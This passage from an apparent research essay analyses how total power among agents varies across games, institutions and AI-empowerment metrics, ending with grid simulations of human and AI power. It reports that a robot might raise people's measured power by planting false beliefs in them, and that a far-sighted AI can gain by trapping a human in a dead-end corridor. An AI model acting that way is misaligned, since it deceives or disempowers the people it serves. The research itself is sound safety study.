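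Influence is still bounded. In a side project called *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, Stavrianos defined a player's impact as how much their action shifts the expected outcome. He proved that the variances of all the impacts add up to at most the variance of the outcome. If voters' wishes are independent and evenly balanced, the squares of their chances of being decisive therefore add up to at most 1. With three voters, the sum is 1 under a dictator, 3/4 under majority rule and 3/16 under unanimity.

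The squares of the voters' chances of being decisive have a limited sum. This is a kind of scarcity, since one voter who is always decisive leaves no influence for anyone else. But the sum of the chances themselves can grow as voters are added. Under majority rule, it is 1.5 with three voters and about 2.5 with nine, each of whom is decisive about 27% of the time. Stavrianos hoped to derive a limit on power from the limit on impact, but left that step as a conjecture.

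### Four sites in secure possession

Voters share one outcome, but the argument about scarce power usually concerns resources that only one agent can hold. Suppose two agents divide four sites. Each site's value to each agent is a separate random number, uniform between 0 and 1, so the agents' goals are independent. Each agent chooses the best site it holds and receives that site's value. Neither can use or alter the other's sites.

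As in the single-agent theory, an agent with k sites has power k/(k + 1). An agent with none has power 0.

| Division of sites | First agent's power | Second agent's power | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| 3 and 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1.25 |
| 4 and 0 | 4/5 | 0 | 0.8 |

Every row has four sites, but total power changes with how they are divided, so a fixed stock of resources does not fix total power. If one agent gives the other a site after an equal split, the giver loses 1/6 in power and the receiver gains only 1/12. If it gives up a second site, it loses another 1/2 and the receiver gains 1/20. Each extra site adds less power because an agent with several good options rarely needs another.

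The imbalance shrinks when both agents have many sites. If each starts with ten and one site is transferred, the agent giving it up loses only 1.2 times as much power as the other gains, and both amounts are below 1/100. Small transfers between two agents with many sites are therefore close to zero-sum, but they hardly change either agent's power.

These results depend on how the agents use their sites. If an agent could use all its sites at once and add up their values, k sites would give it power k/2. The total would then be 2 however the agents divided the four sites, even though their goals are independent. If an agent needed all four sites to get anything, total power would be zero until one agent held them all. So a transfer lowers, preserves or raises the total depending on whether additional sites are worth less, the same or more to an agent than the ones it already has.

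Other measures of power can give the same pattern. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a person who can choose any one of k goals and be sure of fulfilling it has log₂ k bits of power. If reaching a particular site counts as a goal, the total is 2 bits when each agent holds two sites and about 1.6 bits when one holds three and the other holds one. The agent that gives up a site loses 1 bit, and the agent that receives it gains about 0.6.

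Secure possession fails both tests of positional power, as the two agents in separate rooms did. An agent has no reason to care how many sites its neighbour has, except when it gives up its own sites to that neighbour.

### Sites that an agent can seize

Now the two agents fight over all four sites, and the winner takes everything. The first agent has a units of arms and the second has b, and each agent's chance of winning is its share of the total. If the first has 30 units and the second has 10, the first has a 75% chance of winning. Economists use the term "contest success function" for a rule that turns efforts into chances of winning. This one is the simplest version of a standard form named after Gordon Tullock.

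The winner chooses the best of four sites, worth 4/5 on average, and the loser gets nothing. The first agent's power before the fight is therefore

$$\text{POWER}_1=\frac{a}{a+b}\times\frac{4}{5}$$

The second agent's power has the same formula with b in the numerator, so total power is 0.8 whatever the ratio of arms. If the ratio moves from 1:1 to 3:1, the first agent's power rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second's falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

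This version passes both tests of positional power when we count arms as an agent's means. An agent with 10 units of arms against a rival's 30 has power 0.2. If only the rival doubles its arms, the agent's power falls to about 0.11. If the agent then doubles its arms too, its power returns to 0.2.

The agents' power is rival-relative here because they can take sites by force, not because their goals are strictly opposed. Their goals are as independent as before. The theorem about constant-sum games does not apply, because the rewards in any one fight add up to the value of the winner's favourite site, which varies from one fight to the next. Only the average over goals is the same for both agents. The total power would still be 0.8 if both agents valued the sites identically, since the loser gets nothing either way, so how far their tastes agree has no effect on either agent's power in this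 game. Realists also attribute states' concern with relative gains to the ability to use force.

A peaceful rule instead lets each agent use one of the four sites. If both want the same site, a coin toss decides who gets it and the other takes their second choice. The agents have different favourites three times out of four, so each gets its favourite seven times out of eight. A favourite is worth 0.8 on average and a second choice 0.6, so each agent has power 0.775 and the total is 1.55. Fighting cuts the total roughly in half, mainly because the winner keeps the loser away from sites that the winner doesn't use.

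The fixed total and the positional character also do not always occur together. Hirshleifer points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that the number a contest success function gives can mean either each side's chance of winning the whole prize or each side's share of it. The table compares these two readings for the four sites.

| Ratio of arms | Powers if the winner takes all | Total | Powers if arms set each side's share | Total |
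|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 3:1 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 and 0.5 | 1.25 |

With proportional division, an agent's power still depends only on relative arms, so it passes both tests, but the agents' total power varies. Both agents also do better than they would in a fight, because the stronger agent prefers three sites for certain to a 3/4 chance of four, and the weaker agent prefers one site for certain to a 1/4 chance of four.

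Even when the winner takes all, total power is fixed only because winning is worth the same to both agents. If the second agent could use only two of the four sites, winning would be worth 2/3 to it instead of 4/5. Total power would then fall from 0.8 towards 0.67 as the second agent gained arms, though each agent's power would still depend only on relative arms.

Passing the second test depends on how arms determine the chances of winning. Hirshleifer also describes a form in which the chances follow an S-shaped curve in the difference between the two sides' arms. With a standard curve, an agent that has 3 units against 1 wins 88% of the time. If both sides double their arms, the difference grows from 2 to 4 and the stronger agent wins 98% of the time. The weaker agent loses power even though both sides' arms grew in proportion. Hobbes's "excess" of one person's power over another's had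 the same problem with the second test.

A headstart has a similar effect. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, works out which assumptions lead to contest rules that give some contestants an advantage before anyone makes an effort. Suppose a defender has 1 unit of arms and a fortress worth 2 more, while an attacker has 3 units of arms. The two sides are evenly matched at 3 against 3. If both double their arms, the defender has 4 units against 6 and wins only 40% of the time.

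Adding sites still increases both agents' power if their shares of the arms stay the same. With eight sites instead of four, the winner's best site averages 8/9, so total power rises from 0.8 to about 0.89, and two equally armed agents each go from 0.4 to about 0.44. Doubling both agents' arms would not change either agent's power. But an agent can lose power if growth also shifts the balance of arms. An agent that starts with half the arms breaks even when the number of sites doubles if its share falls to 45%, and loses power if it falls further. Total power stays below 1 however many sites the agents fight over, but it can approach 2 if possession is secure.

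### The search for a rule based on goal agreement

Stavrianos and Turner hoped to find a general rule linking total power to how far the players' goals agree. In their first post, they suspected that when all players have identical rewards, total power equals the sum of what each could get in the best case. The narrow road game is a counterexample, because the two drivers want the same thing but have less total power at one equilibrium than at another.

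In their second post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* (June 2021), they tried to measure goal agreement first. One candidate was the covariance of the players' rewards, which is positive if the players tend to do well together and negative if one tends to do well when the other does badly. It works for players who randomise, but is 0 whenever everyone's action is certain, whatever the players want.

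The post then turned to total reward. If uᵢ(a) is the reward that player i gets when the players choose the actions a, then

$$\sum_i u_i(a)\;\le\;\max_{a'}\sum_i u_i(a')\;\le\;\sum_i\max_{a'}u_i(a')$$

The left side is the total reward the players actually get, the middle is the largest total they could get together, and the right side is the total if every player could have their own favourite outcome at the same time. Stavrianos calls the first step the coordination inequality, because a gap there means the group could do better with the goals it has. He calls the second the alignment inequality, because a gap there means the players want different outcomes.

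*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) includes an example with numbers for all three terms. Two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car gets 6 on the motorway if it is alone and 3 if both cars take it. On the beach road, it gets 2 if it is alone and 0 if both cars take it. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so at equilibrium both take it and get 3 each, for a total of 6. If they split up, the total is 8. If each could have the motorway to itself, the total would be 12.

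The proposed measure of agreement, α, is the middle term minus the right-hand term. It is never positive, and it is 0 when one outcome is best for everyone. For the cars, α is 8 − 12 = −4. For matching pennies with rewards of 1 and −1, it is 0 − 2 = −2.

The prisoner's dilemma also has an α of −2. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The largest joint total is 4, and the players' best cases sum to 6. Stavrianos says α is the same as in matching pennies only by coincidence, because of the reward sizes he happened to pick. Doubling every reward in one of the games would double its α without changing anyone's preferences.

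The post ends with the connection to power still open, along with the choice of measure. Part of the connection follows from the identity in the previous section, which makes total power at equilibrium equal to the left-hand term of the inequality. This gives

$$\text{total power at equilibrium}\;\le\;\sum_i\max_{a'}u_i(a')+\alpha$$

Disagreement about goals therefore puts a ceiling on total power. For the cars, the ceiling is 12 − 4 = 8 and total power is 6. In matching pennies, the ceiling and total power are both 0. The ceiling applies only at equilibrium. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate, each could get 3 by defecting, so total power is 6, above the ceiling of 4.

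The three-voter game shows why no exact rule can give total power from α alone. Averaged over the voters' wishes, the best-case total is 3 and the largest joint total is 2.25, so α is −0.75. It has this value under majority rule, unanimity and dictatorship, because the voters' wishes don't change and together they can reach either outcome under each system. But total power is 2.25 under majority rule, 1.875 under unanimity and 2 under dictatorship. An exact rule would also have to account for the institutions that turn people's choices into outcomes.

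Sourbut and colleagues later developed a measure that avoids some of α's problems. They put each player's rewards on a common scale, then compare them with the group average and give more weight to players with stronger preferences. Perfect agreement scores 1. They prove that the gap between the largest joint total and the best-case total, which α also measures, is at most a constant times the score's shortfall from 1. The constant depends on the size of the rewards. Their results concern welfare, but they also apply to power because total reward equals total power at equilibrium.

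They also prove that there is no guarantee in the other direction. Some games have only one equilibrium and players who agree almost perfectly, but the players still lose nearly everything they could have had. The traveller's dilemma has this form. An airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner to name a value between 2 and 100. Both receive the lower value, but if the values differ, the airline takes 2 from the owner who named more and gives it to the one who named less.

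The two owners' payments never differ by more than 4, so they agree almost entirely about which outcomes are good, yet their total power at equilibrium is very low. Each does best by naming 1 less than the other does, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2, where total power is 4. If both name 100, they receive 200 between them, and each could get 101 by naming 99, so total power is 202.

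A different approach splits a game into a part where the players agree and a part where they are opposed. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) shows how to do this for any two-player game. The shared part gives both players the average of their two rewards, and the remainder is zero-sum. When one player in the prisoner's dilemma defects alone, the rewards of 3 and 0 become 1.5 each in the shared part, plus 1.5 and −1.5 in the zero-sum part.

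The zero-sum part always adds up to 0, so all of the total reward comes from the shared part. If the game had only the shared part, both players would cooperate and total power would be 4. But defecting gains a player 1.5 in the zero-sum part and loses them only 0.5 in the shared part, so both defect and total power falls to 2. The zero-sum part lowers total power only by changing what the players do.

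For more than two players, researchers use a related split into potential and harmonic games. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) describes potential games as those where a single function can represent every player's incentives, and harmonic games as those where any move that attracts one player gives another a reason to move away. The two splits can differ on what counts as conflict, since *Flows and Decompositions of Games* includes a game that is both zero-sum and a potential game.

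Turner also put the measurement problem to other researchers, and he considers Vanessa Kosoy's answer, in *question about defining alignment in simple setting*, a solution. Kosoy measures how aligned Bob is with Ann by holding Ann's strategy fixed and working out the best and the worst that Bob could do for her. Bob scores 1 if he does the best, 0 if he does the worst, and something in between otherwise. The calculation ignores his own rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, he scores 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, although his preferences are the same in both cases.

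Averaged over the three voters' wishes, Kosoy's measure gives exactly 1/2 to every voter who can affect another under all three rules, because an independent voter helps and hinders the others equally often. So we can't predict total power from this score alone either. The measure gives no answer in matching pennies at equilibrium, because Ann mixes evenly and nothing Bob does can change her expected reward. Kosoy's remedy is to let Bob choose after seeing what Ann has done.

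## How the total depends on what the other agents are assumed to do

The totals for the three voters hold only if everyone votes honestly. If two of them vote to thwart the third, that voter's power under majority rule drops from 3/4 to 0, even though the rule and everyone's goals stay the same. Neither an agent's power in a game nor the total has a definite value until we specify what the other agents do.

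### Taking the others as they are

The simplest choice is to hold the others' actual dispositions fixed. In Tarsney's pizza group, that means everyone goes along with whatever anyone suggests. Say there are four friends and eight possible pizzas, and each friend's value for each pizza is a separate random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A friend who speaks up gets her favourite, so each has power 8/9 and the total is about 3.6. They can't all use this power at once, because if two friends insisted on different pizzas, at least one wouldn't get hers.

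If the friends stop deferring and instead draw lots for who chooses, each gets her favourite a quarter of the time and otherwise a pizza worth 1/2 to her on average. Her power is then about 0.6, and the total is about 2.4. If the lottery is rigged so that one friend chooses half the time, she gains about 0.1 and the others together lose the same amount. The total stays at about 2.4 even if she always chooses. Tarsney expected some rivalry because, without deference, one person can get the outcome she wants only if the others can't prevent it. But the rivalry need not be complete, because a vote that took account of everyone's tastes could satisfy more people than a lottery does.

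In the prisoner's dilemma, total power can depend heavily on whether each player is assumed to cooperate. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. When both cooperate, each could get 5 by defecting, so total power is 10. When both defect, neither can do better than 1, so total power is 2. No outcome gives the two players more than 6 between them, which is what they get when both cooperate. Total power is 10 in that case because it includes regret as well as reward, and each player gets 2 less than they could have by defecting alone.

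A disposition also includes how someone would react. Suppose the game repeats and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. A player who keeps cooperating averages 3 per round. One who defects gets 5 once and 1 from then on, which averages 5 − 4γ with discount rate γ. When γ is above 1/2, cooperating is better, so total power is 6 instead of 10. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the economist Thomas Schelling made this point in 1956, observing that people often keep agreements because they would lose later ones by cheating.

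*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested how far one agent's behaviour can change another's power. The researchers put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grid worlds where boxes can block the way. The user and bystander followed fixed policies, while the assistant learned to increase the user's influence. They measured influence by how much information an agent's actions carry about the future state of the world. This measure differs from option-value power, but both take the other agents' behaviour as given.

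In 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the condition, the bystander had less influence with the trained assistant than with a reference assistant. The rate varied widely with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. However, the bystanders never adapted to the assistant, whereas a person repeatedly blocked by boxes presumably would.

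### Equilibrium

Assuming an equilibrium removes some of the arbitrariness, but a game may have several equilibria with different totals, as in the narrow road example. For example, suppose two players each choose A or B. They get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ.

This game has three equilibria, each with a different total power. The total is 4 if both players choose A and 2 if both choose B. When both choose B, they would both prefer to be choosing A, but a player who switches alone gets nothing. In the third equilibrium, each player chooses A a third of the time. Choosing A then earns 2 × 1/3 and choosing B earns 1 × 2/3, so each player has power 2/3 and the total is 4/3.

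The payoffs alone don't determine which one applies. Schelling found that people often coordinate by noticing which option stands out. When two people win a prize only if they name the same positive integer, most of them choose 1. A player who knows this can win more than half the time by choosing 1. If people instead picked uniformly at random from 1 to 100, a player could win only one time in a hundred. A shared sense of what is obvious can therefore raise both players' power even though the rules stay the same.

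Equilibrium also breaks a basic property of the single-agent theory, in which an extra option never makes an agent less powerful. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose both players can at first only cooperate, so each has power 3. If Ann gains the ability to defect, she uses it, so her power rises to 5 and Bob's falls to 0. If Bob then gains it too, his power rises to 1 and Ann's falls to 1. The total goes from 6 to 5 to 2. Each new option increases its owner's power, but both players end up with less power than when neither could defect.

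Losing an option can help for the same reason. A general who burns the bridges behind his troops cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees this may give way. Suppose two countries are in a game of Chicken. Each gets 2 if neither mobilises and 0 if both do. If only one mobilises, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. If country 1 expects country 2 to mobilise, the most it can get is 1. If it can visibly commit to mobilising first, it gets 3. The 2021 definition leaves out this advantage, as it does with the driver who tears off her steering wheel.

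### The worst case

Turner's first idea was to measure an agent's power as the reward it can guarantee for its goal when all the others try to stop it, averaged over its possible goals. This worst-case power depends only on the game, so we don't need to know how the others behave or which equilibrium they reach.

For a constant-sum game with known payoffs, let wᵢ be the worst-case power of player i, and let every player use the strategy that guarantees wᵢ. Each then gets at least that much, and the rewards add up to c, so the guarantees can't add up to more than c. Combined with the 2021 theorem, this gives

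$$\sum_i w_i\;\le\;c\;\le\;\sum_i \text{POWER}(i,\sigma)$$

With two players, the left-hand inequality becomes an equality by the minimax theorem, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) restate in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*. If the most that one player can guarantee is v, the opponent has a strategy that holds her to v and keeps the remaining c − v, so the two guarantees add up to c.

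*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) proves that two strategies in such a game form an equilibrium exactly when each guarantees its player the most that player can guarantee. So at equilibrium, each player's worst-case power and option-value power are equal. In matching pennies, both are 1/2 for each player. If both players always show heads, their worst-case powers still add up to 1, but their option-value powers add up to 2.

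With three players, the two measures can give different totals. Suppose three players divide a dollar by majority, and each names one of the others. If two players name each other, they get 50 cents each and the third gets nothing. If no two match, everyone gets a third of the dollar. Whatever one player does, the other two can name each other and leave that player with nothing, so all three worst-case powers are 0. Yet total option-value power is 1 at every equilibrium.

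In the dollar game, two players can also gain together at the third's expense while the total stays fixed. In one equilibrium, everyone picks a partner by tossing a coin, and each player has power 1/3. In another, Ann and Bob agree to name each other, and the powers of Ann, Bob and Cat are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Compared with the first equilibrium, Ann and Bob each gain 1/6 and Cat loses 1/3. Ann and Bob may still become rivals if the rules let partners choose any split, because Cat could offer Ann 60 cents to leave Bob.

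Option-value power does not measure what two players could achieve by changing course together. Hughes and colleagues studied a three-player game in which the players split the prize equally if all their choices match. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the other two share the prize. They had two learning programs play against a third player who always made the same choice. The learners could have won half the prize each by both choosing the opposite. Unless they started out doing that, they learned to copy the third player and got a third each. At that point neither learner could gain by switching alone, so each had power 1/3. Among 1,000 randomly generated three-player games, 54% could put two players in a dilemma of this general kind.

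Worst-case power also depends on how well the opponents can coordinate. *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (Buck, Babyak and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game in which three players each say "one" or "two", and a player who differs from both others pays each of them 1. If two opponents secretly toss a coin and both say the same number, the third player loses 2 half the time, for an average of −1. That is also the highest average she can guarantee without knowing their plans. But if the opponents must randomise separately and she knows their odds, she can always choose a reply that averages at least 0. "Everyone else's best efforts" is therefore an incomplete description unless we specify whether the others can communicate.

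The table compares total power in these games under each assumption.

| Game | One example of fixed behaviour | At equilibrium | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10, if both cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Choosing A or B | 3, if one chooses A and the other B | 4, 2 or 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Dividing a dollar | 1.5, if Ann names Bob, Bob names Cat and Cat names Ann | 1 | 0 |

The choice of assumption can even reverse the ranking of institutions. With honest voting, majority rule gave the three voters the highest total power and unanimity the lowest. In the worst case, majority rule gives every voter 0, because the other two can always outvote them. A dictator still has power 1 and the subjects have none, so the total is 1. Under unanimity, a voter who wants the bill to fail can always block it, so it makes sense that people who fear a hostile majority ask for vetoes. Each voter then has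 power 1/2, and the total is 1.5.

Assuming that the other agents do their worst does not by itself make power rival-relative. Two agents in separate rooms can't hurt each other even if they try, so their worst-case powers can still grow together. In a society, the worst-case measure is also usually too pessimistic. If everyone else in a city conspired against one resident, she could guarantee herself almost nothing, but we learn little from this about what she can do on an ordinary day.

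### Predicting how people behave

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham want an AI system to increase people's power without having to learn what each person wants. Their metric relies on a forecast of how people with limited rationality would act, rather than assuming an equilibrium or treating other people as enemies.

A goal in this metric is an event that either happens or doesn't, such as getting home by six. For each goal a person might have, the robot predicts what she would do. Part of her behaviour comes from habit. The rest comes from an imperfect attempt to pick the best action, based on fixed expectations about other people that may reflect social norms. The robot then works out V(g), the chance that she would reach goal g, averaging over the goals other people might have and using its own forecast of what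 they would do. Her power in bits is

$$W=\log_2\sum_g V(g)^2$$

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes that someone can reliably bring about. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. If she can choose only between two fair coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in all, each outcome adds (1/2)² = 1/4 to the sum. The sum is then 4 × 1/4 = 1, and she has 0 bits.

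The metric does make one worst-case assumption, which is that the person expects the robot to take the most harmful action it hasn't publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham don't consider this realistic, but they include it because it gives the robot a reason to make commitments, for example by labelling its buttons, so that people can plan around what it will do.

Norms can raise everyone's power in this metric. Suppose two drivers can reach their destinations only by passing each other on a narrow road, and a rule about which side to keep to raises the chance of passing safely from 50% to 95%. Ignoring any goals that a crash would fulfil, each V(g) becomes 1.9 times as large, which adds nearly 2 bits to each driver's power.

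Limited rationality has the opposite effect when there are too many choices. If a person picks among k options, each serving a different goal, her chance of picking the right one might be eᵝ/(eᵝ + k − 1), where β measures how reliably she chooses. Her power is then greatest at about k = eᵝ − 1. With β = 3, she has 1.6 bits of power with four options, 2.4 with 19, and 1.5 with 100. Option-value power would keep rising as options were added, because it assumes that she always finds the best one.

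When several people are involved, the robot at any one moment prefers the situation with the lowest sum of 2⁻ᵂ over all of them, where W is a person's power in bits. Two people with 1 bit each give a sum of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, so the sum is above 1 however powerful the other becomes. The robot therefore prefers 1 bit each to 3 bits for one person and 0 for the other, even though the second split has the larger total.

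Heitzig and Potham chose this rule to stop the robot from concentrating power among a few people, and they compare protecting a person's last choice to minimal individual rights. In their newer paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, they say that disempowerment is their main worry, so they give no weight to people whose power is unlimited. A parameter sets how strong the protection is. At a value of 3, no gain to seven other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for one person losing their last bit. If total power were fixed, the robot would only have to decide how to divide it. Because the total can vary, the rule must also set how much of it to give up for equality, which is a value judgement.

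Relying on a forecast has its own dangers. Heitzig and Potham point out that a robot might raise people's measured power by giving them false beliefs about one another. In a game like the prisoner's dilemma, for example, people who wrongly expect cooperation may be more likely to cooperate, and so may reach more of their goals. Errors in the robot's model of people would also make its measure of their power wrong. In the earlier paper's only simulation, which had one robot and one person, the robot learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the person's way. With only one person, the simulation couldn't test what happens when people compete, and the newer paper leaves people's influence on one another's power for future study.

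### Power over another agent

So far, an agent's power has meant its ability to achieve its goals, with other people treated as part of its circumstances. Many social scientists instead study the power one person has over another. In 1957, the political scientist Robert Dahl defined A as having power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis (2023) propose a measure of power for teams of learning programs, where one faulty or hostile member might ruin everyone's work. They define the power of agent j over agent i as the reward i would lose if j made its most harmful move now and everyone otherwise kept to their current strategies. If all of j's moves are equally bad for i, j has no power over i, because the harm is inevitable.

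Li and Dennis give the example of a game in which each player can trust, defend or attack. A player who trusts gets 3 unless the other attacks, in which case both get nothing. A player who defends always gets 2. If both trust, each could reduce the other's reward by 3 by attacking, but if both defend, neither can reduce the other's reward. They train agents to maximise their reward minus λ times the power others have over them, so trusting is worth 3 − 3λ and defending is worth 2. The agents therefore defend when λ is above 1/3.

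Total option-value power is 6 whether the players trust or defend, because each player's best reply to either choice is to trust and get 3. Defending removes the players' power over each other but doesn't change what either could achieve.

The two ideas differ most when interests are strictly opposed. At an equilibrium of a two-player constant-sum game, each player is already holding the other's reward as low as possible. Neither can lower it further, so neither has any power over the other by Li and Dennis's measure. The measure captures harm that an agent could do but currently doesn't, so it is nearly useless for strict opponents, though it is useful among partners.

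De Luca (2024), in *A mathematical theory of power*, considers help as well as harm. He distinguishes potential power from actual power, which A has over B when B acts for A's sake. He models this by giving A's payoff some weight in B's decisions, with a negative weight if B acts to spite A. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get −1 if they cooperate and −5 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other gets −6. Each player defects unless the other's payoff has more than a sixth of the total weight in their decision. The deferential friends ordering pizza each have actual power over the others, which is why each can have any pizza she likes.

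A's potential power over B is how much B's welfare would change if A came to care about B or to wish B harm. De Luca calculates B's average equilibrium payoff for every degree of A's goodwill from −1 to 1 and adds up how far each payoff is from B's payoff when A is indifferent. To make games comparable, he divides the result by the range of B's possible payoffs.

In his simplest example, God chooses whether to save or damn a man, who has no choices to make, and God doesn't care either way. The man gets 100 if saved and −100 if damned, so any goodwill or ill will in God changes the man's payoff by 100. The sum over all degrees of goodwill is 200, and dividing by the range of 200 gives 1, which means total potential power. Option-value power would not capture this relationship. If both had random goals with uniform rewards, God would have power 2/3 for choosing between two outcomes, and the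 man would have 1/2, the same as if a coin toss decided his fate.

De Luca argues that potential power can become actual power only if each side has some potential power over the other, because a threat or promise is worth making only to someone who can give something in return. For example, if a man can do nothing for or against God, God has nothing to gain by threatening him.

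## Simulations that measure two agents' power in the same world

We can solve games with a few moves by hand once we specify how everyone behaves, but in a larger world a computer has to work out what each agent would do for many possible goals. In 2022 Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, and Simon Suo, who posts as simonsdsuo, published the first computed values of option-value power for two agents. The agents move around small grids, and the largest experiments are in *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022).

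### One agent learns before the other

Because a game can have several equilibria, and an agent's power can differ between them, Harris and Suo let the agents learn one after the other. They call the first learner the human and the second the AI, but both are simple programs that differ only in which one learns first.

1. The researchers draw a pair of goals. Each goal gives a random reward between 0 and 1 to every joint state, meaning every pair of positions that the two agents can occupy.
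2. The human learns the best way to pursue its goal while the AI moves at random. After that, the human never changes its behaviour.
3. The AI learns the best way to pursue its own goal against this fixed human.
4. For every starting state, the researchers calculate how much reward each agent collects when both act as they have learned.

They repeat this for many pairs of goals and average the results. The order reflects an assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that they would seem to it to be standing still. The human's power in state s is

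$$\text{POWER}_H(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V_H(s)-R_H(s)\right]$$

where V_H is the discounted reward the human collects, and the average covers both agents' goals. The AI's power has the same form.

The AI's figure is option-value power in the usual sense, since the AI has learned its best response. The human's figure is lower than its option-value power because it measures the expected reward from the human's old policy now that the AI is present. It leaves out the human's regret, which is what the human could gain by learning again, so the two figures add up to the agents' total expected reward. If the two rewards always added up to the same number, total power on this measure would be constant however badly the human played. Turner at first wrongly expected the same of the 2021 definition.

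### Unrelated goals on a nine-cell grid

The smallest experiment uses a three-by-three grid. Each agent can be in any cell, and they can share one, so there are 81 joint states. Harris and Suo calculated both agents' power in every state and then the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means that one agent's power rises linearly with the other's, and −1 means that it falls linearly as the other's rises.

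When both agents had the same goal, the correlation was necessarily 1, because they received the same reward at every step. The human's power was 0.914 with the human in the centre and the AI in a corner. It was 0.921 with their places swapped, so the human had slightly more power when the agent that could adapt held the best position.

When the goals were independent, the correlation was about −0.5. The human now had the most power when it stood in the centre and the AI was stuck in a corner, and it lost power when the AI had more room to move. Harris and Suo call this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default" because the agents value opposite situations even though their goals are unrelated.

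They also tried goals between these two extremes. The correlation between the agents' powers reached zero when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2. That threshold depends on how they mixed the cases, because a goal correlation of 0.2 meant that the agents had identical goals one time in five and unrelated goals otherwise. The threshold might be different for agents with the same goal correlation whose goals always overlapped a little. Harris and Suo also warn that correlation would be a poor measure of agreement in practice, because a human's and an AI's goals can match in most situations while the AI's favourite outcome is one of the human's worst.

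### Why the agents conflict without touching

The agents on this grid can pass through each other, so neither can block the other. They affect each other because each agent's reward depends on where both agents are. The human might get a high reward for standing in a corner while the AI is in the centre, but a low one for standing there while the AI is next to it. As Harris and Suo note, each move by the AI gives the human a completely different set of rewards.

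Working through a one-step version of the set-up by hand shows why this reduces the human's power. Suppose the agents care only about the next reward. If the human has two moves and the AI has to stay put, the human takes the better of two random rewards, which is worth 2/3 on average. If the AI also has two moves, each of the human's moves can lead to either of two rewards, and the human can only pick the move with the higher average. Averages vary less than single rewards, so the human gains less from choosing and expects 37/60, or about 0.62. The AI knows what the human will do, so it takes the better of its own two rewards and expects 2/3.

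| Human's moves | AI's moves | Human's power | AI's power | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 1.28 |

The correlation across these four situations is about −0.17, yet the total is highest when both agents have the most freedom. The AI's power depends only on its own number of moves. This would explain why the AI's power hardly changed with the human's position in the full experiments.

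The AI in this version does nothing to exploit the human. Its goal is unrelated to the human's, so its moves are effectively random from the human's perspective, and a partner that moved at random would reduce the human's power just as much. For agents that look one step ahead, the negative correlation therefore comes from unpredictability.

The conflict would disappear from the nine-cell grid if each agent cared only about its own position. Each agent's power would then depend only on its own cell, and since every pair of cells occurs exactly once among the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' power would be 0. Real goals are somewhere in between. For example, a shopkeeper cares a lot about where a competitor opens a shop but not about where the competitor goes on holiday.

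### The maze and the blocked corridor

Harris and Suo then used a maze with 31 cells and 961 joint states, keeping the goals independent. They tried short-sighted agents, with a discount rate γ of 0.1, and far-sighted ones, with γ at 0.99. They ran each case again with a rule that the agents could not share a cell.

| Agents | Correlation if they can share a cell | Correlation if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
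| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The short-sighted case without the rule fits the one-step account well. In one pair of states, the human is in the same place, but the AI is in a corridor with three possible moves in the first state and at a junction with four in the second. The human's power is 0.680 in the first and 0.653 in the second. If the human has four moves, averaging over the AI's possible moves predicts about 0.67 and 0.65.

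The rule against sharing a cell makes the agents interact physically for the first time. In the corridor state, the agents are side by side and the human can no longer move towards the AI, so the human's power falls to 0.640. It barely changes in the junction state, where they are further apart. The AI also loses power when the agents are adjacent. Short-sighted agents therefore have a common interest in keeping their distance, and these shared losses raise the correlation from −0.54 to −0.45.

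Far-sighted agents can gain more from the rule. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and an AI standing near the mouth can shut the human in. The human has little power in the two cells where it can be trapped this way, and the AI's power is higher there than anywhere else in the maze. These states lower the correlation from −0.32 to −0.45. The other case ends at the same figure by coincidence, since the rule adds a shared danger there and an opportunity for the AI here.

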